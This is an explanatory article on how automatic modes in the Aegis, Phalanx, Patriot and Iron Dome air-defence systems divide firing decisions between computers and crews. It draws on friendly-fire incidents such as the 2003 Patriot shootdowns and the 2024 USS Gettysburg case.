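Testing is harder for outsiders to follow. The Navy tests new Aegis software on land first, then with the combination of equipment on each ship, and finally at sea. Druggan said the middle step is needed because ships of the same type differ in many small ways. These tests cover the software that executes the rules. A crew that changes a rule a few hours before entering a danger area, as *Stockdale*'s crew changed their radar settings and tactics, cannot repeat the whole process. However, Aegis has a built-in automated training system,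 according to *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992). A crew could use simulated tracks to see what a new rule would do, although it would find only the problems it thought to simulate.

### Iran Air 655 was not an automatic shot

On 3 July 1988 *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner its crew had mistaken for an Iranian F-14 fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The timeline in the Department of Defense report shows that people carried out every step that released the missiles, although some websites imply that the ship was in Auto-Special.

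The radar first detected the airliner 47 nautical miles away. About four minutes later, the officer coordinating air defence told his superiors that the ship intended to engage at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. They told him to warn it first. Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and gave the order when the aircraft was about 10 miles away. The sailor supervising the missile system then asked the anti-air warfare coordinator to confirm the order aloud, received the confirmation and pressed a button marked "FIRING AUTHORIZE". The ship fired two missiles. Seven minutes and eight seconds passed between first detection and interception.

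If the ship had fired in Auto-Special, it could have launched the missiles without the order, the confirmation or the button press. The case is therefore an example of people deciding under pressure with a computer's help, and it is poor evidence about what automatic firing does.

The same report records that one of the ship's two Phalanx close-in guns was out of order. The other was in "AAW AUTO" (automatic anti-air warfare) mode but could not fire because "hold fire" was on. As with Aegis, the mode alone did not determine whether the gun would shoot.

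### Phalanx and its correction of fire

Phalanx needs fewer decisions from its crew because it has only one main job. The crew chooses an automatic air mode or a manual one, can adjust the speed limits that separate threats from other objects, and can keep the gun on hold. The installation also blocks fire in directions where the gun would hit the ship. The crew does not write rules as Aegis crews do, so the limits built into the design matter more than anything a captain adds.

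The Phalanx gun carries two radars under its white dome. The search radar sweeps the sky around the ship. When it detects objects that meet the limits for speed and course, the computer estimates which will be dangerous first. It then points the tracking radar, which has a narrower beam, at that object to measure its position and movement precisely enough to aim. The computer calculates where the target will be when the shells arrive, turns the gun and opens fire once the target is within range. When it assesses the target as destroyed or no longer dangerous, it stops firing and moves on to the next.

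Phalanx tracks its own shells as well as the target because aiming by calculation alone would often miss. Wind, barrel wear, a small misalignment of the mount or a turn by the missile can each put the shells slightly off. The radar measures the angle between the stream of shells and the missile, and the computer moves the aim by that amount within fractions of a second, while the gun is still firing. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting.

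The gun has little time for corrections. Suppose it opens fire at 1,500 metres and its shells average 900 metres per second. If the missile flies at 300 metres per second, the first shells meet it after 1.25 seconds, and it would reach the ship 3.75 seconds later, which is enough time for several corrections. If it flies at 850 metres per second, the first shells meet it after 0.86 seconds, and only 0.9 seconds remain. In practice the gun needs to destroy the missile earlier, because the wreckage of a missile destroyed a few hundred metres away can still hit the ship. Druggan therefore said that Phalanx is usable against many anti-ship cruise missiles but not all.

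The Phalanx gun also has limited ammunition. At its highest rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, it empties a 1,550-round magazine in about 20 seconds. Firing at a false target uses up part of that supply and leaves the gun pointing the wrong way. A crew can avoid this waste by keeping Phalanx on hold until a threat appears, but it must then remember to release the gun.

In manual air mode, the gun still finds and tracks the target, but a crew member gives the command to fire. The crew cannot correct the aim, so the computer does nearly the same work as in automatic mode. A newer version adds a camera that lets a sailor pick out small boats and other slow targets, for which tests for missile-like speed are of little use.

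On an Aegis ship, Phalanx is the innermost layer of a larger defence. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lists it among the main parts of the Aegis Combat System, alongside the long-range missiles. Because the gun has its own radars, it can engage a missile that the ship's main radar has missed. This independence is useful in a last line of defence, but it means the crew has to control two systems. Setting the Aegis missile switch to non-firing does not necessarily put the gun on hold.

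### The land version against rockets and mortars

In the mid-2000s the US Army adapted Phalanx to defend its bases in Iraq. The adapted system, Centurion C-RAM (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar), is essentially the ship's gun on a trailer. Its targets are smaller than anti-ship missiles, fall steeply and do not fly towards the gun. The system therefore has to test whether an object will land on the base, rather than whether it will hit the ship.

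The Army connected the gun to other radars that detect a launch, sound a warning for people on the base and give the gun crew some notice. A rocket fired from 4 km away takes about 29 seconds to land, by the estimate in the earlier table. But the gun can hit the rocket only in the last part of its flight, so approval that comes when the rocket is already overhead is too late.

Firing on land is also more dangerous to bystanders, because shells that miss can fall on people instead of into the sea. The land version therefore uses ammunition that destroys itself in the air. Helicopters and other aircraft fly near a base far more often than near a warship under attack. Published descriptions of the guns in Iraq generally include a final check by a soldier before firing, largely to avoid hitting friendly aircraft. They are less clear about how often crews relied on that check and how often on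 agreed flight routes and sectors where the gun was blocked from firing. The same gun can thus be under closer human control on land than at sea, although the missile's speed leaves the crew no more time to decide.

### Patriot's two modes

The fullest public account of Patriot's automatic mode is *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years of work on Patriot and related systems. Hawley describes a large gap between Patriot's two modes. The semi-automatic mode kept the operator in the loop and gave the crew somewhat more help than Hawk, the Army's previous missile system, while the automatic mode was derived from a different system.

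A systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic for its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once Safeguard had permission to begin, its computer ran the battle mostly without human input. Safeguard was meant to stop nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit and waiting could be disastrous. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly fighters and radar clutter. The automatic mode went into Patriot because the logic was available and might be useful against a large Cold War attack.

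Before a battle, the crew enters the battery's position and what it has to protect, sets the mode and readies the launchers. In both modes, the radar then finds and classifies an object. According to Hawley, people join at the next step, when they add outside information and apply the rules of engagement. The modes differ at the decision to fire, but in both the operator can abort the interceptor in flight.

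The Patriot crew sits in an engagement control station, a shelter on a truck, and works from symbols and data on a console, usually without seeing the target itself. A battalion headquarters coordinates several stations, and an Air Force command grants permission to engage, so a crew member who presses the button may be acting on a decision made elsewhere.

The Army's early instructions told Patriot crews to avoid automatic mode. Studies that Hawley worked on before the system entered service in the 1980s had supported the view that its logic was too "brittle" for ordinary air threats, meaning that it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. Crews did use automatic mode against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in 1991 because, in Hawley's view, the process was too complex and too short for a person to take a direct part in.

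Bertuccelli's figures, which leave a tactical control officer 10 to 60 seconds to check a ballistic missile, are compatible with this if they refer to a different task. In that time a person can often approve or reject firing at one incoming missile, but cannot calculate the interception, choose a launcher and time the shot. A system could therefore leave permission to a person and automate the rest. Patriot's automatic mode automates the permission too, and Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is mostly "all-or-none", with few points at which operators can influence the logic while it runs.

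Bode and Watts argue that, besides being able to abort, operators must understand how the system selects targets, know the situation around them and be able to question the system's targeting decisions. A Patriot crew in automatic mode can still abort, but it has little opportunity to question those decisions before launch.

Patriot crews can set different firing modes for ballistic missiles and aircraft. In 2003, batteries in Iraq operated in what Hawley calls "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". This reserves automatic firing for the targets that leave the least time to respond. It works only if the system classifies its targets correctly, because an aircraft mistaken for a missile can be fired on automatically.

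### The launcher switch that failed in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. Commanders responded by having batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until a crew returned at least one launcher to ready. Hawley thinks the commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot.

Like the Aegis firing switch, the standby setting prevented automatic firing, but a person could release it without meaning to fire. Radio interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so a ready launcher was all the system still needed to fire, and the first available one did. There was no ballistic missile to hit. The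 interceptor searches for its target with its own seeker in the last part of its flight, and it found and destroyed a US Navy F-18.

According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. If the director had ordered a switch to semi-automatic mode before ordering the launchers readied, the system would have waited for approval to fire. Standby therefore prevented automatic fire only until the launchers were readied. After that, the system could fire without further human approval.

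The crew could still have tried to abort, but only while the interceptor was in flight. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the director had enough evidence to end the engagement after launch and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considered unwarranted.

After this second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific authorisation. Hawley writes that this practically took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots when he wrote in 2017. Having to get approval from a distant headquarters can cancel the benefit of automatic mode, unless the commander approves a whole category of targets in advance.

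### Iron Dome and the disputed last step

An Iron Dome battery has a radar, a control centre and usually three or four launchers, each with up to 20 Tamir interceptors. The parts can be some distance apart and communicate by radio. Before an attack, the crew enters the areas the battery must defend, such as a town or a power station.

The radar detects a rocket and tracks its climb. The control centre's computer normally prepares an interception only if the predicted impact is inside a defended area. The battery launches a Tamir interceptor and sends it updates on the rocket's position. The Tamir uses its own sensor for the final approach, and its warhead explodes close to the rocket.

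An Iron Dome crew sees incoming rockets on a map, with their predicted points of impact and the interceptions that the computer proposes. Published accounts disagree about whether the crew must then approve a launch. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, describes a computer that recommends a response to an operator, who is barely "in the loop" because he or she must decide immediately whether to fire. Many press accounts instead describe a system that launches by itself while soldiers "on the loop" watch and can cancel an interception.

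Both descriptions could be correct. The battery may have two modes, as Patriot does, and soldiers may use one for a few rockets and the other for a barrage. Neither kind of account is strong evidence by itself. Human Rights Watch was an outside observer describing a system that had been in service for less than two years, and a journalist who writes that Iron Dome "automatically" intercepts rockets may mean only that it calculates the interception automatically.

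Flight times give some support for an automatic option. Iron Dome's advertised minimum range is about 4 km, and by the earlier estimate a person has no time to decide on a rocket fired from that distance. If a person had to approve each shot, the system could not protect a town against the nearest launchers unless its machinery were much faster than the estimate assumed. An approval rule is plausible for rockets fired from 10 km or more, but doubtful for those fired from the border. Even under such a rule, a soldier facing a barrage might approve the computer's whole list of interceptions with one keystroke.

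### What the four systems leave to people

Public sources confirm that these modes exist but contain little about how they are used. Officials and the manufacturer describe the Aegis rules only in general terms, and the released text of the 1988 investigation has a heading for combat systems doctrine with nothing under it. DOT&E's assessment for the 2025 financial year also reveals little about performance, because the office classified its finding on the effectiveness of one recent version and had insufficient data on the others. It did publish continuing concerns about the reliability of the Aegis display system, which gives the crew their picture of the situation, and of the main radar, which supplies the tracks that the rules act on.

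Hawley gives a detailed insider's account of Patriot, but his main examples date from 2003 and his judgement from 2017, and the Army may have changed the software and procedures since. The Phalanx firing cycle is well known, but its threshold values and the time that ships spend in automatic mode are not. Of the four systems, Iron Dome is the one for which it is least clear whether a person must act before launch, which is the most important question for autonomy.

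The table compares what is known. It covers the usual settings, so a particular unit's orders may be stricter.

| System | Set beforehand | Automatic once the crew allows it | Left to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Doctrine statements, identification rules, radar priorities and mode | Tracking, matching tracks to rules, choosing and timing interceptors; launch in Auto-Special and in some cases in Auto | Writing and activating rules, the firing switch, approval in the other settings, and the veto |
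| Phalanx | Air mode, speed limits and blocked firing directions | Search, tracking, choice of target, aiming and its correction, opening and ceasing fire | The hold-fire control, and the command to fire in manual mode |
| Patriot | Position, what to protect, mode and launcher status | Classification and the engagement calculation; launch in automatic mode | Approval in semi-automatic mode; in automatic mode, halting the engagement or aborting the interceptor |
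| Iron Dome | Defended areas | Tracking, predicting the impact and planning the interception; launch as well, in some accounts | Approval in some accounts, only a veto in others |

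## Limits on what the systems may shoot at

Armed forces accept automatic firing in air defence partly because the targets are missiles, rockets and shells, which have nobody on board. This restriction holds only if the computer can tell a missile from an aircraft, which it does mainly by measuring how each object moves. In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot units were not assigned to shoot at aircraft. They still destroyed two allied jets in eleven engagements, because the system had classified both as missiles.

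### How motion stands in for "missile"

Engineers define a target class by setting limits on an object's speed, height and course, and on the strength of its radar echo, which roughly indicates its size. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), Patriot's computers calculate each object's altitude, speed and trajectory. They use the results to separate planes from missiles, tell types of missile apart and predict where a missile will land. Any object that stays within the limits set for missiles is labelled a missile.

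| Measurement | Why it suggests a missile | What else can match it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ballistic missiles fly several times faster than jets | A false track made from the echoes of different objects or radars |
| Altitude | Sea-skimming missiles fly a few metres up | Helicopters and low-flying fighters |
| Trajectory | A ballistic missile follows an arc to a predictable point | A false track that happens to fit such an arc |
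| Radar return | Most missiles reflect less than a crewed aircraft | Drones, large birds, some modern fighters |
| Closing course | An attacking missile heads for the ship or the radar | An aircraft returning to a base near the radar |

Ballistic missiles are the easiest class to define this way. On the flat-Earth estimate used earlier for flight times, a missile with a range of 150 km must reach √(gR), or about 1,200 metres per second. That is nearly five times the usual speed of a jet, so a radar that measures correctly should not confuse the two. Anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal, are harder to define because their designs differ in speed, height and angle of dive, and a jet can match some designs.

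Automatic fire at missiles is also easy to justify in public. Missiles carry no crew, few harmless objects dive at a ship or a radar, and US policy now bars supervised systems of this kind from selecting people as targets. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, suggested that states could first use lethal autonomy in easier settings, such as air defence, where forces rarely encounter civilians or can easily identify them.

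Iran Air 655 is a serious counterexample to the second half of that claim. The crew of *Vincennes* reported that the airliner was descending, as an attacking aircraft might, while the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded it climbing. *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents, discusses the possibility that the computer automatically changed the airliner's track number, so that a crew member who asked for data under the old number got the altitude of a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. An engineer on the Aegis project had earlier argued unsuccessfully for a display of how fast each aircraft's altitude was changing. The crew used a motion test, as the computer does, but applied it to the wrong data.

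Limits on motion can also cause a system to reject a real missile. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to engage a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Army investigators blamed a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran without a restart. The computer uses its clock to predict where a missile will be at the radar's next look, then checks for an echo there. For a missile flying at 1,600 metres per second, a clock error of a third of a second moves the predicted position by more than 500 metres.

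### Two Phalanx accidents

Phalanx has simpler tests than Patriot, and two accidents show what can go wrong with them. On 25 February 1991 Iraq fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles towards the battleship USS *Missouri* off Kuwait. *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar and draws missiles away. By the usual account, the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode, targeted the chaff and put several rounds into *Missouri*. Chaff slows down soon after launch, so the gun's speed test should have rejected it, and it is unclear why it didn't. The accident also showed that shells that miss or pass through a target can hit whatever is behind it, a danger that limits on target class don't address.

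In June 1996 an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx shot down the aircraft, and both crew members ejected and survived. An aircraft and the target it tows have almost the same speed and course, so they are hard to tell apart by motion alone. The accident is also usually blamed in part on an officer's order to fire too early. It is therefore better evidence about the weakness of defining targets by their motion than about automatic mode.

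### The Tornado that matched a missile

Patriot was allowed to fire at only two kinds of target in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its main task was to stop ballistic missiles, and it could also fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defence.

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait as the second of a pair. It had just begun to descend and was at about 5,500 metres when a Patriot battery's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an IFF query, received no reply and launched an interceptor, which killed both airmen. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF inquiry.

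The limits for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide. The RAF board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. According to The Cove, an Australian Army site, the system's analysis included the Tornado's speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, and the fact that it was flying in a pair. None of these ruled it out as a missile. The pilot was following the published speed and height procedures for returning to base, so an aircraft could obey the rules for friendly flights and still match the missile class.

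The Tornado matched the system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile only briefly. The board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Narrower criteria, or a rule that the match must last longer, would have reduced the risk. Either change would also have delayed fire at a real anti-radiation missile, which attacks the radar that the battery needs to defend itself.

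IFF should have prevented the error. Coalition aircraft used two codes, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply that triggered no cockpit warning, and the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shooting. The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a cause, but a transponder without power would probably not have answered in either mode.

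The evidence points to a human decision to fire. CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes the battery as semi-autonomous, with a person approving each engagement. The Ministry of Defence wrote that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide. Some press accounts suggest otherwise, such as FlightGlobal's (2004) report that the system was "operating in autonomous mode". The British inquiry, however, used "autonomous" to mean that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. Hawley's description of batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles is also consistent with a human decision to fire, since that setting does not cover anti-radiation missiles.

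The operators had a minute, which is longer than a destroyer crew may have against a sea-skimming missile, but the time did not help because they had only the computer's label and a missing IFF reply, both of which the computer had already used. Requiring their approval could have prevented the shooting only if they had doubted the label or had other information, such as a wider picture of friendly flights from headquarters. Their training had taught them to trust the system and fire early. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reported that US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the crew. The British board's longer list of causes explains more, because a transponder fault is dangerous only if the battery treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile.

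### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

The next day, 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 south of Najaf in Iraq. The battery did not launch a missile, but the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery's radar. No soldiers were hurt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, thought the pilot probably knew a missile radar had locked on to him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one. If so, the pilot, too, inferred an enemy from a signal that a friendly system could produce. Public accounts do not establish how the battery's computer had classified the F-16 or which mode the battery was in.

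### The F/A-18 and the false ballistic missile

Shortly after midnight on 2 April 2003, two Patriot interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala as it returned to its carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Patriot system had reported a ballistic missile. An F/A-18 cannot fly like a ballistic missile, so the error was probably in the system's track of the aircraft and not in the limits it used to define a ballistic missile.

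Interference between radars is the most likely explanation. A radar calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to go out and come back, so a battery that picks up an echo of another battery's pulse calculates the wrong distance. A timing error of 100 microseconds shifts the object by 15 km, and several such errors in a row can form a false flight path. Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist, offered this as a hypothesis in MIT Technology Review. *Machine Failing* states more firmly that when Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses produced false ballistic missile paths, known as "ghost tracks".

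Hawley's explanation for the hit is that the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18. Postol likewise argued that the interceptors had made large course corrections to reach aircraft on very different paths from the expected ones. If they are right, the target class limited the launch but not which object the interceptor hit. A seeker that accepts any object in its search area can hit an aircraft even when the ground computer has correctly classified a real missile somewhere else.

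The error seemed more convincing because several crews shared it. One battery reported a missile to the battalion's command centre, which accepted the track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to the investigators, these reports left the operators "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But two radars of the same design, looking at the same aircraft and possibly interfering with each other, do not provide independent observations. CNAS points out that many copies of one autonomous weapon can fail in the same way at once, whereas people tend to make different mistakes in the same situation.

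*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a television reporter who had travelled with Patriot units, adds detail from unnamed Army sources. The computer showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the second battery, known as Echo. Both points came from the same track, so neither could confirm it. Operators could have opened another display to see whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked. About 100 miles to the south, another battery saw the track of White's wingman change from unknown to ballistic missile. Its officers had more time and, despite orders to launch, examined the flight data and held fire.

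In Hawley's account, the order to make the launchers ready triggered an automatic shot. In the Washington Post's account, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which would make it a direct human decision. The passage of the official summary quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* mentions only an order to "launch status", which broke procedure and after which the interceptors launched. That wording fits Hawley's account and Riggs's. The investigation could not settle every detail because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

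### Whether anyone could have foreseen the errors

Scharre uses the two shootdowns as examples of "normal accidents", failures that become inevitable over time when the parts of a complex system interact quickly and in ways that nobody predicted. *Machine Failing* accepts that the ghost tracks fit this theory fairly well but argues that other causes were known and preventable, and traces them to a development process that brought operators in too late to change the design. The Defense Science Board's findings on IFF support this argument, because Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises and nobody had fixed it.

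There had also been warnings that Patriot could detect missiles that were not there. *False Alarms and False Targets*, part of the US Defense Department's GulfLINK account of the 1991 war, includes a section on Patriot's false detections and a soldier's recollection that radar had confused returning B-52 bombers with Scuds. Hawley also heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in that war. Before the 2003 invasion, a Patriot unit in Jordan saw false missile tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs was in a Patriot operations centre in Kuwait when a contractor's employee ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers said they had nearly fired on a Navy F/A-18. The Army already knew that Patriot could show friendly aircraft as missiles, though the particular chain of events that killed White may have been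 hard to predict.

### Why a small error rate still produces shootdowns

In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units. Nine were successful engagements against ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives 25 percent (three of twelve) because it adds the F-16 incident. The lower figure is the better measure of wrongful firing because Patriot did not fire at the F-16.

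The 18 percent share is high because there were few missiles and many jets, and it does not mean the system often confused the two. The Defense Science Board compared some 41,000 coalition flights with the nine missile engagements and gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1, though the figures work out to about 4,600 to 1. The two shootdowns amount to about one in every 20,500 flights.

To see how the rate affects the ratio, let p be the chance that a single friendly flight ends in a Patriot engagement. The expected number of wrongful engagements is 41,000p, and their share of all engagements is 41,000p / (41,000p + 9).

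| Chance per friendly flight (p) | Expected wrongful engagements | Share of all engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the 2003 record) | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 | 0.5% |

A system that wrongly engaged only one friendly flight in 10,000 would still direct almost a third of its engagements at friendly aircraft. The rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000 to bring that share down to 1 percent. Two events are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, which puts the rate between one in 170,000 and one in 5,700.

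If Patriot had engaged 900 Iraqi missiles and still made the same two mistaken shootdowns, those mistakes would have been 0.2 percent of its engagements. The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with nine missile engagements in 30 days. The share of mistaken engagements in one war is therefore a poor guide to the share in another, unless the mix of missiles and aircraft is similar.

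Counting by flight also understates the number of chances for error. The Board put the number of Patriot units at about 60. If each had observed every flight once, they would have made almost 2.5 million observations. No unit saw every flight, but units could observe the same aircraft many times, and the Board estimated that the possible observations ran into the millions.

A second, independent check can greatly reduce mistaken shootdowns. Suppose motion tests mistake one flight in 1,000 for a missile and IFF fails on one in 100. If the failures are unrelated, both happen on one flight in 100,000, and the expected number of shootdowns in 41,000 flights is 0.4. If IFF fails on one flight in ten, the expected number rises to four. These rates are invented, but they show why the Board gave so much weight to Mode 4. A broken transponder also stays silent for the whole flight, so every battery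 that queries the aircraft gets the same misleading result.

Riggs reported hundreds of false tracks, far more than the number of shootdowns. Patriots destroyed only nine real Iraqi ballistic missiles and left another six alone because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If there were 200 false tracks and 15 real missiles, only 7 percent of the missile symbols on the screens would have been real. That assumes one symbol per object, and many false tracks may not have threatened a defended area. It still suggests that crews prevented other shootdowns by refusing to believe the screen. On the day after White's death, Echo Battery's radar showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers did not trust the system and held back. Riggs's sources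 believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

Coyle asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft when no Iraqi aircraft had flown during the war. But a ban on shooting at aircraft would have changed little, because the computer had labelled both jets as missiles. The crews needed a rule to check any "missile" that could be an aircraft a second time before firing, because with no Iraqi aircraft flying, any aircraft was probably friendly.

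### Slow drones and the missing gap in speed

The motion tests depend on missiles moving differently from everything else. Few harmless objects fly at 290 metres per second five metres above the sea. But a propeller-driven attack drone flies at roughly 50 metres per second and perhaps a few hundred metres up, much like light aircraft, helicopters and the defenders' own drones. The naval officer quoted earlier was describing this difficulty in saying that drones behave like airplanes.

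Widening the invented Aegis rule from earlier to include drones would also put friendly aircraft at risk. If the crew lowered the minimum speed from 250 to 40 metres per second and raised the maximum height from 100 to 1,000 metres, the friendly fighter that the old rule excluded, flying at 230 metres per second and 600 metres up, would meet every condition, and the system would fire at it. Adding a maximum speed of 100 metres per second would exclude the fighter in normal flight, but jets slow to about 70 metres per second to land on an aircraft carrier, and helicopters routinely fly at about that speed.

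A small drone reflects roughly as much radar energy as a large bird, so a filter that removes birds by the strength of their echoes may remove drones as well. Radar also detects objects with weak echoes at shorter range, because detection range is proportional to the fourth root of the reflecting area. If a radar detects an object with a reflecting area of one square metre at 30 km, it detects one of a hundredth of a square metre at about 9.5 km. A small drone flying at 50 metres per second still takes 190 seconds to cover that distance, about twice as long as the slower sea-skimming missile takes from the radar horizon. With a single drone, the crew usually has time to look, but the radar gives them little information to tell whether it is a drone or a bird.

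On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18, which shows how hard it can be to tell these objects apart when they are all in the sky at once. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the Houthis fired drones and anti-ship cruise missiles at the *Harry S. Truman* carrier group hours after it first struck targets in Yemen. *Gettysburg* then fired Standard missiles at American jets, destroying one F/A-18 and narrowly missing another, according to the summary of the Navy's investigation in Defense Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025).

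Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the ship had falsely identified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts that the two airmen saw the launch and at first thought the ship was aiming at an attack drone they had been looking for. The jet was descending towards its carrier when its pilot saw the missile rise, and a cruise missile aimed at the carrier would also have been closing on it. Because the ship mistook the jet for a missile, the incident is only indirect evidence about drones. It does show that a crew sorting a mixed raid can classify a friendly aircraft as a missile, even when people take part in the decision.

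Large numbers of drones strengthen the case for automatic fire, because a crew may not have time to check each one. If a check takes 10 seconds, one officer can check at most 19 drones in 190 seconds, and fewer after subtracting the interceptors' flight time. Against mixed raids such as Iran's in 2026, a crew could allow automatic fire only at ballistic missiles and require human approval for slow tracks, which Patriot's separate settings already allow. The drones would then be less likely to lead to automatic fire on a helicopter, but a jet that the computer mislabels as a ballistic missile would have no more protection than White had near Karbala.

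## Limits on where and for what purpose they may fire

A jet that the computer mislabels as a missile can still escape automatic fire if it is outside the zone where the system may shoot, or if it is not heading for anything the system protects. Armed forces combine these two limits because neither is enough alone. A battery limited only by zone could fire at an aircraft that was flying away. If the only requirement were a defensive purpose, a commander could justify destroying a bomber on a runway a thousand kilometres away.

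### Zones and corridors

American planners first list the assets that matter, such as ports, airfields and headquarters, and decide which of them the available batteries can cover. A battery's defended area is the ground it can protect against ballistic missiles from its position. This area depends on the attacking missile as well as the interceptor, and it shrinks against faster missiles because the interceptor has less time to reach them.

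Planners also divide the airspace into zones. Surface-to-air missiles defend against enemy aircraft and missiles in a missile engagement zone, and fighters do so in a fighter engagement zone. The two zones can lie side by side or one above the other, so that friendly pilots know where their own side's missiles are likely to fly. In a joint engagement zone, fighters and missiles operate in the same airspace, which raises the risk that missiles will hit friendly fighters. Commanders accept that risk mainly when they trust their information about who is where, or when they want every available weapon against low-flying cruise missiles.

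Range and bearing limits can restrict automatic fire much more tightly. Some versions of the Standard Missile can fly more than 150 km, and a circle of that radius around an Aegis ship covers about 70,700 square kilometres. The invented Aegis rule from earlier allows automatic fire only within 25 km and between bearings of 200 and 310 degrees. That slice covers about 600 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of the circle.

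Safe-passage corridors let friendly aircraft cross a missile zone on their way home. Planners publish a route with its width, heights and times, and air defence crews treat an aircraft that keeps to it as friendly. This can work even when the aircraft's IFF has failed. But an enemy who learns the route can use it too, so commanders may station fighters to check that no enemy aircraft is following a returning strike force. A damaged aircraft may be unable to keep to the route, and crews may take a departure from it as a sign of hostility.

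The Defense Science Board called for safe return corridors after the 2003 shootdowns. A corridor protects aircraft from automatic fire only if the firing criteria take account of it. The Tornado was following the published return procedures but still matched Patriot's criteria for a missile.

### Weapons control orders

Commanders also issue weapons control orders, which state how sure a crew must be before it fires. "Weapons free" permits fire at any target that the crew has not positively identified as friendly. "Weapons tight", the normal setting, permits fire only at targets identified as hostile. "Weapons hold" permits fire only in self-defence or on a higher command's order.

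| Order | Unknown track | Track identified as hostile | Missile directly threatening the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | May fire | May fire | May fire |
| Tight | May not fire | May fire | May fire |
| Hold | May not fire | Only on a higher order or in self-defence | May fire |

An order can cover one area, one period or one kind of target. A commander can put ballistic missiles on free and aircraft on tight, or declare a small free zone around a government building while the surrounding region stays on tight. These orders are given to people, so a crew using automatic mode has to translate them into settings. The invented Aegis rule applies to unknown tracks, so if an order of tight covered those tracks, the crew would have to change that condition to "hostile" or turn the rule off.

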